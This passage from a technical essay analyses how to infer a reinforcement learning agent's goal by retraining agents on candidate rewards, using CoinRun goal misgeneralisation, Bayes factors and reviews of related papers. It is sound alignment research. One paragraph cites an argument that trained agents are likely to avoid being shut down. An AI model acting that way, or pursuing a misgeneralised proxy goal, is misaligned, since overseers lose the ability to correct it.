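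Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had set the penalties themselves, so they could measure the error against the true values, which were 0.33 and 0.67 for two kinds of terrain and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for three. On grids 9 and 11 cells wide, they could also calculate the exact likelihood if they left out the few paths longer than 12 steps. Over 30 repetitions, ABC recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact calculation, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Random guessing did worse. ABC also worked on larger grids where the exact calculation took too long.

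The posterior showed what the data left uncertain, which a single best guess would have hidden. In one example, the path lengths determined the ratio of two penalties but not their overall size, and in another, both penalties remained uncertain.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's other experiment used data from people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. They modelled the user as an agent that moves its eyes over eight items, loses reward for every millisecond it spends, and gains reward for finding the right item or correctly giving up. They used people's search times, and whether the item was in the menu, to infer how long each glance lasts, how long selecting an item takes, and how likely people are to remember the whole layout. They tried 1,000 settings of these parameters, training a new agent on 5 million simulated searches for each.

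The best-fitting agent was fitted only to the users' times, which it matched fairly well. It took 980 milliseconds when the item was present, against 970 for the real users, and 430 against 470 when it was absent. But its eye movements differed noticeably from theirs. It made 3.1 when the item was present, where people made 2.2, and 1.4 when it was absent, where people made 1.9. Nobody knows the true parameters for those people, so such side checks are the only test available. A CoinRun comparison has the same weakness, because a new agent could match the target agent's rate of missed coins by getting stuck a lot. The summary therefore also needs to record whether the agent reaches the end.

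Some of the method's efficiency would not carry over to CoinRun. In the gridworld, similar penalties produce similar routes, so each training run also gives information about neighbouring settings, and the algorithm can treat differences between seeds as noise around a smooth surface. In CoinRun, the candidate goals "coin" and "end" have no such surface between them, so the observer has to train repeatedly on each. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also suggest saving time by starting each new agent from one already trained on a similar reward. That would be a bad idea for retraining-based inference. Brown and Young found that earlier training can leave lasting preferences, which could change the goals the observer is trying to compare.

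A more basic limit is that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume an agent that behaves optimally for its reward, and use Q-learning only to find a near-optimal policy. In the gridworld, they use the same grid for training and comparison, so a simulated agent has no opportunity to learn a proxy goal that later diverges from its reward. Their 30 repetitions show that the inference works with this kind of simulator.

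Networks trained on CoinRun with the coin reward can misgeneralise, so they may run past the coin where nearly optimal agents would go to it. Replacing nearly optimal agents with trained networks is easy, because the inference uses only simulated behaviour, whatever produced it. But doing so can make the two candidate goals harder to tell apart.

### Simulating with randomised planners

A simulator doesn't have to learn. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) uses a path planner of a kind common in robotics. Given a start and a goal, the planner grows a tree of random branches until one of them can reach the goal in a straight line without hitting an obstacle, then shortens the resulting path. Each run involves thousands of random choices, so nobody can calculate the probability of a particular path, but generating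 a new path takes very little time.

The simplest inference algorithm starts with a guess at the goal and a path to it simulated by a planner. It repeatedly proposes a different goal, runs the planner again, and tends to keep the new goal and path if the path fits the observations better. The rule for accepting a proposal would normally include the probability of the path, which is unknown. That probability cancels because the planner itself generates the proposed path, so the probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

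In one example, a simulated drone flies past an enclosure. When the enclosure has an opening at the bottom, the inferred goals lie outside it, because a drone heading inside would have taken the shorter route through the opening. When the researchers block the opening, the same observed path makes a goal inside fairly plausible. In another example, the researchers filmed two people walking around tables towards a common meeting point. The estimated probability that the two shared a destination rose from 0.63 early in the walk to 0.82 later, which resembled the trend in the judgements of 30 human observers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the examples quite preliminary.

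This approach depends on fast simulation. The drone example used 480,000 proposals (480 searches of 1,000 each), which would be infeasible if each simulation meant training a network for 30 hours. For harder cases, the researchers trained a neural network to predict some of the planner's hidden choices from the observed path, which made the search much faster. In a training run, the hidden choices include the initial weights and every random draw over 200 million steps. It's hard to see how any method could infer those from a few episodes of CoinRun.

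Randomised planners make more realistic mistakes than an agent that slips at random on individual steps, because a planner can follow a whole roundabout route. But each path it finds ends at the goal it was given. A planner with the coin as its goal will never run past it to the end of the level, so it can't represent the failure that makes CoinRun interesting.

### Learning the map from behaviour to reward

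An observer can also collect behaviour from many agents whose rewards are known and train a network to predict reward from behaviour. The training runs still take as much compute, but the observer can reuse them for every new agent of the same kind.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, came close to this with a network that takes an unfamiliar agent's past episodes as input and predicts its future behaviour. In their most relevant experiment, they trained 120 agents by deep reinforcement learning in small mazes. An agent earned the most reward by visiting a subgoal and then taking its preferred object out of four. Some agents were blind, some had sight but no memory, and some had both. The researchers trained 10 agents with different seeds for each combination of agent kind and preferred object, then tested the network on another 120 agents trained from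 new seeds.

The network's internal description of the test agents separated them by kind, although it received no labels for kind. It also separated the agents that could see by preferred object. For blind agents, the part of the description that covered the preferred object stayed at its starting value, which was correct because a blind agent's behaviour gives little indication of which object its training rewarded.

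The network also revealed a split that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about among the agents with sight but no memory. Some explored the maze by following the wall on their right, and others followed the wall on their left. The researchers hadn't rewarded either habit, so chance in training probably determined which one an agent learned. This is evidence that an observer has to train from several seeds to see the range of habits that one setup can produce.

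Of the methods described here, this one uses data most like that used in retraining-based inference, because it learns from real training runs and is tested on seeds it wasn't trained on. But the experiment didn't include agents known to have learned the wrong goal, and the network only had to predict behaviour, not identify a reward. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, its predictions were also worse for types of agent missing from its training set.

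In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to directly predict the reward for a given state from several recordings of behaviour. They prove that with enough data, and a sufficiently flexible network that is trained perfectly, the output approaches the average reward under the posterior. The proof requires that the behaviour given to the network in use come from the same distribution as the behaviour in its training data.

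The tests used simulated robot arms, mostly with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. For a pick-and-place task, the recordings showed an arm that only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. A new agent trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the recorded behaviour made no progress. The approach needs plenty of data. With harder recordings, in which the arm circled an incorrect position, the figure was 78% with the full data but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each.

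Schwarzer and colleagues also tried recordings in which the arm reached for a consistently wrong place, such as the mirror image of the target. The network still inferred good rewards, because it can learn to reverse a consistent error from enough examples. This is desirable when the errors are a person's. If someone always points a little to the left of the cup they mean, a good assistant learns to look to the right of where they point.

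For a misgeneralised agent, the same ability leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the network learns from coin-trained agents that run to the end of the level, each labelled with the coin reward. It will learn to associate running to the end with the coin reward, and will predict that reward for the target agent. If the collection also contains an equal number of end-trained agents that behave identically, the network's best prediction is the average, a reward of 5 for the coin and 5 for the end, which was not used to train any agent. Labelling each agent with the place it actually goes to instead would require first testing it on levels where the coin is not at the end, and the same tests would reveal the target agent's goal without any network.

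### Whether anyone has run the full test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which researchers trained new agents on each candidate reward and used them to infer the goal of an agent known to have misgeneralised, though a small trial could be in an appendix or a blog post. The closest work addresses related problems.

Armstrong and colleagues had a human choose between the possible rewards for CoinRun, so they did not need to infer the original agent's goal. Their formal definition of misgeneralisation also leaves out the training process. An agent misgeneralises if it behaves as a maximiser of some other reward $R'$ in both the training and the test environments, while a maximiser of the true reward would behave that way only in the training environment. A simulator of optimal agents fits that definition better than a simulator of training runs.

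Brown and Young (May 2026) studied the same relationship in the opposite direction, trying to predict from what is known about an agent's training how it will behave in unfamiliar environments. They trained agents with more than 100 different training pipelines and tested each on more than 250 environments outside its training. In retraining-based inference, predicting behaviour from training supplies the likelihood.

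A collection like theirs could support a small version of the missing test. An experimenter could set aside one agent, hide how it was trained, and use the others' behaviour to infer which reward it had been given. The experimenter could then check whether that reward or the object the agent actually prefers better predicts where it goes in environments not used in the inference. The reward and the preferred object would have to differ for at least some agents, because otherwise a correct answer would not show which one the method had found.

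## Which levels the new agents are trained on decides the answer

To infer the CoinRun agent's goal by retraining, an observer has to choose which levels to train new agents on. Training them on the original levels, the natural choice because the target agent learned on them, can never favour the coin over the end of the level or vice versa, however long the observer watches the target agent. Training them on randomised levels does favour one goal, but it answers a different question. Both claims are derived from published premises, and nobody appears to have checked the argument by training agents. The success rates in the argument are invented unless a source is named.

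### Original levels cannot separate the two rewards

Suppose the observer trains one group of agents on a coin reward, which gives 10 for touching the coin, and another on an end reward, which gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. The result depends on three premises.

1. The learning algorithm uses the reward function only through the rewards that the agent receives in training. Shah and colleagues note that the training data of many reinforcement learning algorithms are transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. PPO learns from data of this kind.
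2. Both groups have the same network, algorithm, levels, length of training and rule for ending an episode, and the observer draws their seeds in the same way.
3. The two rewards are equal on every transition that an agent could make in the original levels. The coin always lies at the right-hand end there, so an agent that reaches one reaches the other.

Take one agent from each group and give both the same seed. They start with the same weights. With the same weights and the same random draws, they take the same actions and pass through the same states, and by the third premise they receive the same rewards. The algorithm therefore makes the same change to both networks. This reasoning applies again to the next batch of experience, and to every batch after it, so training ends with two identical networks. In symbols, $\pi_{\text{coin},\omega} = \pi_{\text{end},\omega}$ for every seed $\omega$,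 and therefore

$$p(\tau \mid \text{coin}) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, p(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{coin},\omega}) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, p(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{end},\omega}) = p(\tau \mid \text{end})$$

The Bayes factor is exactly 1 for any path $\tau$.

The proof holds wherever the target agent produced that path. Even if the observer moves the coin, makes the end wall permeable or records a million episodes, the recordings will show an agent that ignores coins, and they will be exactly as probable under one reward as under the other. An observer who began with a probability of 0.9 that the reward was for the coin will finish with 0.9. Examining the network doesn't help either, because the two groups have the same weights as well as the same behaviour.

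In practice, parallel calculations on a graphics processor can make two runs with the same seed produce different agents. If we treat that difference as another random draw, the groups contain the same mix of agents instead of matching pairs, and the Bayes factor is still 1. If the observer uses different seeds for the two groups, a difference may appear in a small number of runs, but only by chance.

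A noisily optimal model avoids the tie because it calculates the best action afresh in each level, so it uses the reward for a coin in the middle. Training on the original levels never uses that part of the reward function. As a result, the more faithfully the observer reproduces the target agent's training, the less the observer can learn from the target's behaviour about which of these rewards it had, and more computing power doesn't help.

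### Candidates that break the tie

Even small changes to the end reward violate the third premise. If the character can jump over the coin and touch the end wall first, a reward triggered by the wall is positive on a transition where the coin reward is zero. To make the two rewards match exactly, the observer has to trigger the end reward where the coin lies in the original levels. An agent that touches the wall would usually take the coin a moment later, so I don't expect the mismatch to matter much, but the proof no longer applies.

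A reward for each step to the right breaks the tie completely. Suppose the reward is 0.1 for each step right and -0.1 for each step left, so that an agent can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. An agent trained on this reward that dies halfway through a level still receives something for the distance it covered, while an agent trained on the coin reward receives nothing. The two groups' training data therefore differs from the first step, and they end up with different networks.

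But the networks can differ without the agents pursuing different goals. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended objective, meaning that they give reward more often, and a reward for moving right is a dense version of what the target agent already does. Agents trained on either reward would probably run past coins. If 19 of 20 agents trained on the rightwards reward matched the target agent, and 18 of 20 trained on the coin reward did, the Bayes factor would be about 1.06. A larger factor could come from an incidental effect of the denser reward, such as more careful jumping, so the observer would have to check which behaviour produced it.

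Multiplying the reward by a constant mostly leaves the tie in place. Langosco and colleagues normalised their rewards, which usually means dividing each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Raising the reward for reaching the end from 10 to 20 doubles that estimate too, so the network learns from almost the same numbers.

The first premise also fails for a program that reads the reward function and plans with it, because the program uses the values for displaced coins even if it never encountered one in training. An observer can cause the same leak by accident if they save several versions of each new agent and keep the one that scores best by its own reward in randomised levels. That selection uses the information that training left out.

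### Why more test levels do not help

In inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to resolve an ambiguous reward is to observe the agent in other environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability comes from different ways of writing the same incentives. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment built from those states. They also include the constant reward in this category, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

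In one example, an agent in a gridworld always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows which goal it has. In one new layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with full control over the environment can remove this second kind of ambiguity to any desired precision. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, and the odds at that point show how good the state is. Many states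 can share one experiment, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision.

They also simulated an experimenter who could change a maze of 10 by 10 squares only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method using observations of the agent in a single maze had an average error of more than 5, where the error is the largest mistake about any square's reward.

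*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to agents that pursue reward but also randomise between actions. For these agents, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant.

By these definitions, the coin and the end of the level are experimentally unidentifiable as goals in the original levels, and a randomised level should separate them. That holds for the agents Amin and Singh assume, which act optimally for the same reward in every environment. But when the coin moves, a trained network carries over the policy it learned on the original levels instead of working out a new one. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralisation to training that never includes a situation in which the two objectives call for different behaviour. An observer who retrains agents on those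 levels faces the same ambiguity. To remove it, the observer has to include randomised levels in the new agents' training, because testing them in more environments afterwards comes too late.

CoinRun also limits which changes of representation are harmless. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change how Amin and Singh's agents behave, because they act forever, but a CoinRun episode ends when the agent reaches the coin. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and the discount factor of 0.999, an agent that took the coin after 100 steps would get a return of about 19. One that stayed alive for all 1,000 steps without taking it would get about 63, so an agent trained with this bonus would learn to wait.

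### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, divide an environment's states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They call the rewards that training does not rule out the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best one in each visited state. In their example, CoinRun, the set includes both the coin reward and the end reward. The two groups of states stay separate there because a level with the coin in the middle never turns into one with the coin at the end.

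This set is larger than the set of rewards that tie under retraining. A reward belongs to it if it makes the same actions best in visited states, whereas rewards tie only if they are equal on every transition an agent could make. The rightwards reward is compatible with training wherever the way to the coin leads right, yet it produces different training data. A reward of zero everywhere is also compatible, but retraining easily rules it out. The PPO settings of Langosco and colleagues included a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so a network with no other reward would learn to move at random and would not get past the obstacles as the target agent does.

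So retraining on the original levels can discard some rewards that merely fit the training behaviour. This depends on how a reward guides learning on those levels, and the reward's values on other levels have no effect.

Krakovna and Kramar use the set to argue that trained agents are likely to avoid being shut down in new situations. Their argument assumes that training gives the agent a goal drawn uniformly at random from the set, which they list among the simplifications that later work should relax. CoinRun is a reason to relax it, because several training seeds produced agents that run past coins, and a uniform draw would not obviously favour the end of the level so consistently. New agents trained on the original levels would be useful for measuring which goals training actually favours, even though they can't be used to distinguish the coin reward from the end reward.

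### Randomised levels and the danger of touching a coin

If the new agents train on randomised levels, the two rewards reinforce different behaviour, which breaks the tie between them. Agents with the coin reward should learn to seek coins, and agents with the end reward should learn to run to the end. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over just the last fifth of the level was enough to teach agents to seek them. The target agent runs past coins to the end, so it should resemble the end-trained agents. If 18 of 20 end-trained agents matched it and 1 of 20 coin-trained agents did, the Bayes factor would be 18, and an observer who began with even odds would put the probability that its goal is to reach the end at about 0.95.

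CoinRun's rules spoil this comparison, because touching the coin ends the episode. For an agent rewarded only for reaching the end, a coin in the middle of the level is as bad as lava. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained by the standard method touched the coin in about 59% of randomised levels. An end-rewarded agent that was equally indifferent to coins would get no reward in those levels and average at most about 4.1 out of 10. Training would therefore push it to jump over coins or go around them, which the target agent never had a reason to learn.

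This difference could reverse the verdict, depending on what the observer measures. Suppose that end-trained agents learn to dodge coins so well that they touch only 15% of them, while coin-trained agents get 80%. The target agent, at 59%, is 21 points from the coin-trained agents and 44 points from the end-trained ones. An observer who compared only these rates would conclude that the target had the coin reward, when in fact it bumps into coins by accident. Comparing how the agents move when a coin is in view would work better, though an agent that jumps over every coin is still a poor match for one that ignores them.

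The rule for ending an episode therefore has to change, and the simplest fix is to end each training episode when the agent earns the reward it is being trained on. Coin-trained agents would play by the usual rules, while end-trained agents would pass through coins without ending the episode and finish at the end of the level. In the original levels, where the coin is at the end, the new rule is equivalent to the old one. Under the new rule, an end-trained agent has no reason to seek or avoid coins, so its rate of accidental contact with them should rise towards the target agent's 59%.

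With this repair, each candidate consists of a reward and a rule for ending the episode, so the observer no longer changes only the reward. I prefer this to using the same rule for both groups, where each reward is given once and the episode continues, because these networks receive only the current image. Under a shared rule, the end of the level would look the same before and after an end-trained agent had collected its reward, so the same image would sometimes lead to a reward of 10 and sometimes to nothing. That would make the value network harder to train for no benefit.

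When the observer compares the agents, touching a coin should not end the episode for any of them, including the target. Otherwise an accidental touch would cut the recording short before the agent showed where it was going. An agent's behavior after it reaches the goal it trained on matters little, because its training episodes ended there.

### As the share of randomised levels rises

The new agents could also train on a mixture of levels, with a share $\alpha$ of them randomised. Suppose that coins are harmless to end-trained agents and that an observer starts with even odds. We can then plot the observer's posterior for the end of the level against $\alpha$.

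At $\alpha = 0$ the curve starts at exactly 0.5. End-trained agents should behave in much the same way all along it, because moving the coin never changes their reward. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the coin-trained agents. If 90% of end-trained agents match the target agent and a fraction $q(\alpha)$ of coin-trained agents do, the Bayes factor in favour of the end is

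$$B(\alpha) = \frac{0.9}{q(\alpha)}$$

While coin-trained agents still run past coins, $q$ stays near 0.9 and the posterior stays near 0.5. The posterior rises to 0.6 when $q$ has fallen to 0.6, and to 0.75 when $q$ has fallen to 0.3. The curve then flattens, reaching about 0.95 at $q = 0.05$. The remaining doubt comes from the few coin-trained agents that still behave like the target.

The curve could start to rise at a very small share, since Langosco and colleagues saw a large change with only 2% of levels randomised. However, they measured how often agents missed coins, while $q$ is the fraction of agents that behave like the target, so their result gives only a rough idea of where the curve rises. In another of their experiments, the cheese lay somewhere in a region around the upper right corner of a maze, and agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large,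 which suggests that the curve can rise much later.

The way levels are chosen during training also affects which goal the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares random sampling of levels with methods in which an adversary chooses levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. In a task with cheese in the corner of a maze, all the adversarial methods led to the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from the proxy, and some did at even lower shares. Random sampling still produced misgeneralisation at shares where these methods did not. With one exception among the methods and tasks, the adversary picked the distinguishing levels more often than chance would. The outcome therefore depends on the share of distinguishing levels the agent trains on, which may be well above their share in the collection.

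If touching a coin ended the episode for everyone, the curve might dip below 0.5 before it rose. An agent that ignores coins touches them in 59% of randomised levels, the figure used earlier, and misses them in 41%. A coin-trained agent could therefore gain in 41% of those levels by seeking coins, while an end-trained agent could gain in 59% by dodging them. At some small shares of randomised levels, end-trained agents may already dodge coins while most coin-trained agents still ignore them. The target agent would then look more like the coin-trained group. I don't know whether real networks would learn in that order, but the observer should rule it out before trusting a verdict from a mixture.

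| Levels for the new agents | Coin-trained agents | End-trained agents | Verdict on the target agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Run to the end | Run to the end, with identical networks | None: the Bayes factor is 1 |
| Mixture, coins harmless to end-trained agents | Change from ignoring coins to seeking them as the share rises | Run to the end and ignore coins | Moves from even odds towards the end |
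| Randomised, coin ends every episode | Seek coins | Run to the end and dodge coins | Depends on the measure, and may favour the coin |
| Randomised, coins harmless to end-trained agents | Seek coins | Run to the end and ignore coins | Favours the end |

### Which reward trained it, or which goal it serves

The CoinRun agent's goal is the coin if we mean the reward it trained on, and the end of the level if we mean the goal its behaviour serves. Shah and colleagues call the first the design objective, the one the designers used to build the system, and the second the revealed objective, the one that best describes what happens. They also include an ideal objective, which is what the designers had in mind.

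There is a good case for asking about the training reward, because it is a matter of record. Nobody has to settle what it means for a network to have a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goals depend on the observer's model doesn't apply. Training new agents on the target's own levels is also the correct way to calculate the target's likelihood. If the simulation is accurate and the prior matches how often each reward is used, verdicts with a probability of 0.8 will be right 80% of the time. An auditor who doubts a company's account of how it trained a system might want to know the training reward. If two rewards tie, the auditor should be told, and a Bayes factor of 1 correctly indicates the tie.

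But for the CoinRun agent, that reward is already known. I think the proper aim here is to find the goal that the agent's behaviour serves, because we need to know that goal to predict or correct a misgeneralised agent. This requires training the new agents on randomised levels. They then serve as reference examples of how a coin-seeker and an end-seeker behave when each has the same kind of network as the target.

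With this choice, the observer simulates a training process that the target agent never went through, so the resulting number is not the probability of the target's behaviour given its reward. The verdict "end reward" is false as a claim about training.

The observer must also know which features to vary. In CoinRun, the relevant feature is the coin's position. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity as a core difficulty of preventing misgeneralisation, and it is just as hard for this test. Someone who already knows to move the coin could watch the target agent in a few levels with randomised coin positions, without training new agents. Retraining would help most where the behaviour is hard to interpret by eye. For example, new agents without memory would show how often a coin-seeker fails to go back for a coin that has left the screen.

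Langosco and colleagues don't distinguish between inferring an agent's behavioural objective, the goal it appears to pursue, and inferring the reward it was trained on. They suggest the training-based likelihood as a way to get a posterior over behavioural objectives, but don't specify which levels the new agents should be trained on. If the new agents are trained on the original levels, the result is a posterior over training rewards, so the method can't recover the behavioural objective in their main example.

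The two aims can also require different answers when the original training included a few randomised levels. Suppose a target agent was trained on the coin reward with 2% of its levels randomised, and that one in ten such runs still produces an agent that runs past coins. If the target is one of these agents, faithful retraining will favour the end reward, which correctly predicts where the target goes but is not the reward it was trained on. The auditor would have been unlucky, since the method would be right about most agents trained this way.

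Both kinds of retraining can contribute if we treat the agent's goal $g$ as a separate step between reward and behaviour:

$$P(g \mid \tau, R) \propto P(\tau \mid g)\, P(g \mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the known training reward. Training new agents on $R$ in the original levels gives an estimate of $P(g \mid R)$, which is how likely this training is to produce a coin-seeker rather than an end-seeker. Training new agents on randomised levels gives an estimate of $P(\tau \mid g)$, which describes how each kind of agent behaves. If 19 of 20 agents trained on the coin reward in the original levels were end-seekers, the probability that the target agent is an end-seeker would be about 0.95 before anyone had watched it.

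The formula assumes that the reward affects behaviour only through the goal. Brown and Young's maze agents stayed partly attracted to objects from an earlier stage of training, which suggests that a single goal may be too simple a description. The observer also has to sort the 20 agents into coin-seekers and end-seekers, and the practical way to do that is to move the coin.

### Inferring what the designer wanted

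The ideal objective has its own inference problem, and the solution to it resembles the tie in the original levels. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a designer has written down and try to infer what the designer really wanted. They treat the written reward as evidence about good behaviour in the environment that the designer had in mind, and not as a definition of good behaviour everywhere. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^{*}$ the true one and $\tilde M$ the training environment, their model is

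$$P(\tilde r \mid r^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r^{*}(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

In words, a designer is likely to write rewards that lead an agent to score well on the true reward in the training environment. The path $\xi$ comes from a nearly optimal agent pursuing the written reward in that environment, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing such rewards.

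The test case is a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass, using a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot to account for in the reward. An agent that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava. Because the training map has no lava, a reward that punishes lava leads to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the inference leaves both open. An agent that plans for the worst of the remaining possibilities goes around the lava.

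In another version, which is closer to CoinRun, two sensors give the same terrain readings throughout training but different readings for some squares in the test map. The written reward uses one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have fitted the training map equally well. The cautious agent goes to a target for which both sensors give the same reading.

Under this model, a written reward for the coin in CoinRun would be equally good evidence that the designer wanted the agent to get the coin and that the designer wanted it to reach the end. The original levels don't distinguish the two goals, so the posterior equals the prior, as it does under retraining. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer what the designer wanted from a written reward, using simulated agents that plan well, whereas retraining is a way to infer a reward from a trained agent's behaviour, using agents that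 may misgeneralise.

"Inverse Reward Design" also makes good use of the uncertainty that remains. Its agent stayed out of the lava by planning for the worst case. The paper notes that this would also keep an agent away from an unexpected pot of gold, and suggests that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better remedy. An observer of the CoinRun agent has no designer's wish to ask about, but can move the coin and see what the agent does. Retraining on the original levels doesn't use that observation to decide whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level.

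## How many episodes and training runs a verdict needs

An observer who trains new agents on randomised levels has to decide what to record in each episode, how many episodes to record and how many agents to train. The number of training runs limits how certain the verdict on the target agent's goal can be, even if the observer records many episodes of each agent. Recording another episode takes much less compute than training another agent, but it only improves the estimate of how the agents already trained behave. The rates in the calculations below are invented unless a source is named.

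### What to record

Whether the agent takes the coin is the easiest result to record, but it is weak evidence of the agent's goal. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent took 59.13% of coins, the right-moving script 55.50%, and the coin-seeking ACE agent only 71.70%.

An agent's final position doesn't reliably show which goal it has learned. Under the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, taking the coin ends the level, so an agent heading for the far end of the level stops in the middle if it bumps into a coin there, just as a coin-seeker would. If touching a coin doesn't end the episode, the agent carries on to the far end, but a coin-seeker may do the same after touching its coin, because its training never covered what to do next.

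Recording whether the agent reached the end without touching the coin is better than counting captured coins, because it distinguishes an agent that ran past the coin from one that died on the way to it. Langosco and colleagues used this to measure goal misgeneralisation.

Turning back for a missed coin could be even stronger evidence, since an agent heading for the end has no reason to do it. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a single level, so nobody knows how often a coin-seeker turns back. To measure it, the observer would need levels where the character can still get back to the missed coin and where the coin stays on the screen, because the network has no memory.

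The permeable-wall test distinguishes agents that move right from agents that seek the wall, but a coin-seeker that missed its coin might also go through the wall. The observer therefore needs this test only if "go to the end wall" is one of the candidate goals.

### How many episodes

If an agent's behaviour is fixed, each episode multiplies the Bayes factor, so the logarithms add. One nat of evidence, the unit for natural logarithms, multiplies the factor by about 2.72.

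Suppose a coin-seeker takes the coin in 95% of randomised levels and an end-seeker takes it in 55.5%. For a target agent that takes it in 59.13%, the average evidence per episode in favour of the end-seeker is

$$0.5913\,\ln\frac{0.555}{0.95} + 0.4087\,\ln\frac{0.445}{0.05} \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

Twenty episodes give about 11.5 nats, or odds of roughly 100,000 to 1. Most of this evidence comes from missed coins. Each miss multiplies the factor by 8.9 and each capture multiplies it by 0.58, so the result varies a lot by chance. With 12 captures and 8 misses, the factor is about 62,000, but with 14 captures and 6 misses it is only about 270.

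The assumed 95% is also optimistic. If a coin-seeker takes only 71.7% of coins, as the ACE agent did, each episode gives about 0.034 nats of evidence, and reaching the same odds takes about 340 episodes. The ACE agent had only 100,000 steps of training on its chosen reward, so an agent trained on randomised levels from the start might do better.

The table compares these figures with the other two statistics. Its rates for those are invented.

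| What the observer records | Coin-seeker | End-seeker | Target agent | Nats per episode | Episodes for 100,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the coin, with a very skilled coin-seeker | 95% | 55.5% | 59.13% | 0.58 | 20 |
| Takes the coin, with a coin-seeker like the ACE agent | 71.7% | 55.5% | 59.13% | 0.034 | 340 |
| Reaches the end without touching the coin | 3% | 30% | 30% | 0.46 | 25 |
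| Turns back for a missed coin in view | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.81 | 14 |

Small differences in coin capture need far more episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 59.13% and 55.50% at the 5% significance level, the observer needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.5913 \times 0.4087 + 0.555 \times 0.445\big)}{(0.5913-0.555)^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

episodes in each group. Armstrong and colleagues tested on 50,000 levels, which is more than enough. But that difference says little about the agent's goal, so it would be better to record a more informative statistic than to collect thousands more captures.

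Episodes take little compute compared with training. A thousand of them take at most a million steps, or 0.5% of the 200 million steps in one CoinRun training run.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more training runs

The odds of 100,000 to 1 favour one kind of behaviour over another. They would apply equally to the candidate rewards only if the coin reward always produced a coin-seeker, and it may not. An agent's episodes all share one training seed, so they can't show how often a different seed would have produced an agent that behaves the same way.

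Suppose a fraction $q$ of training runs on the coin reward produce agents that behave like the target, and the rest produce coin-seekers. Suppose also that every run on the end reward produces an agent like the target. Let $L_E$ be the probability of all the recorded episodes if they came from an agent like the target, and $L_C$ their probability if they came from a coin-seeker. Averaging over training runs gives

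$$P(\text{episodes} \mid \text{coin}) = q\,L_E + (1-q)\,L_C, \qquad P(\text{episodes} \mid \text{end}) = L_E$$

The Bayes factor in favour of the end reward is therefore

$$B = \frac{L_E}{q\,L_E + (1-q)\,L_C} = \frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,L_C/L_E} \le \frac{1}{q}$$

More episodes make $L_C/L_E$ smaller, but they don't change $q$. If $q$ is 0.1 and each episode gives 0.58 nats, the factor is about 6.6 after 5 episodes and 9.7 after 10. After 20 it is almost exactly 10, its upper limit. By then the observer is practically certain that the agent runs past coins. The remaining doubt is whether it is one of the 10% of coin-trained agents that do so.

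If only a fraction $r$ of end-trained agents behave like the target, the limit falls to $r/q$. For new agents trained on the original levels, where the two rewards tie, $r$ equals $q$ and the limit is 1.

Real agents won't all be perfect coin-seekers or perfect end-seekers. For example, some coin-trained agents may go for coins on the ground but ignore those on high ledges. The factor then approaches the share of end-trained agents that behave like the target divided by the share of coin-trained agents that do. Very long recordings could push this ratio above $1/q$ by revealing differences unrelated to the goal, such as the timing of jumps, but the larger factor would no longer measure evidence about the goal.

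Additional target agents would help even when more episodes don't. If two agents trained on the same unknown reward from different seeds both run past coins, the limit rises to $1/q^2$, or 100 when $q$ is 0.1. This works only if the observer has more than one agent to explain and knows that they were trained on the same reward.

### How many training runs

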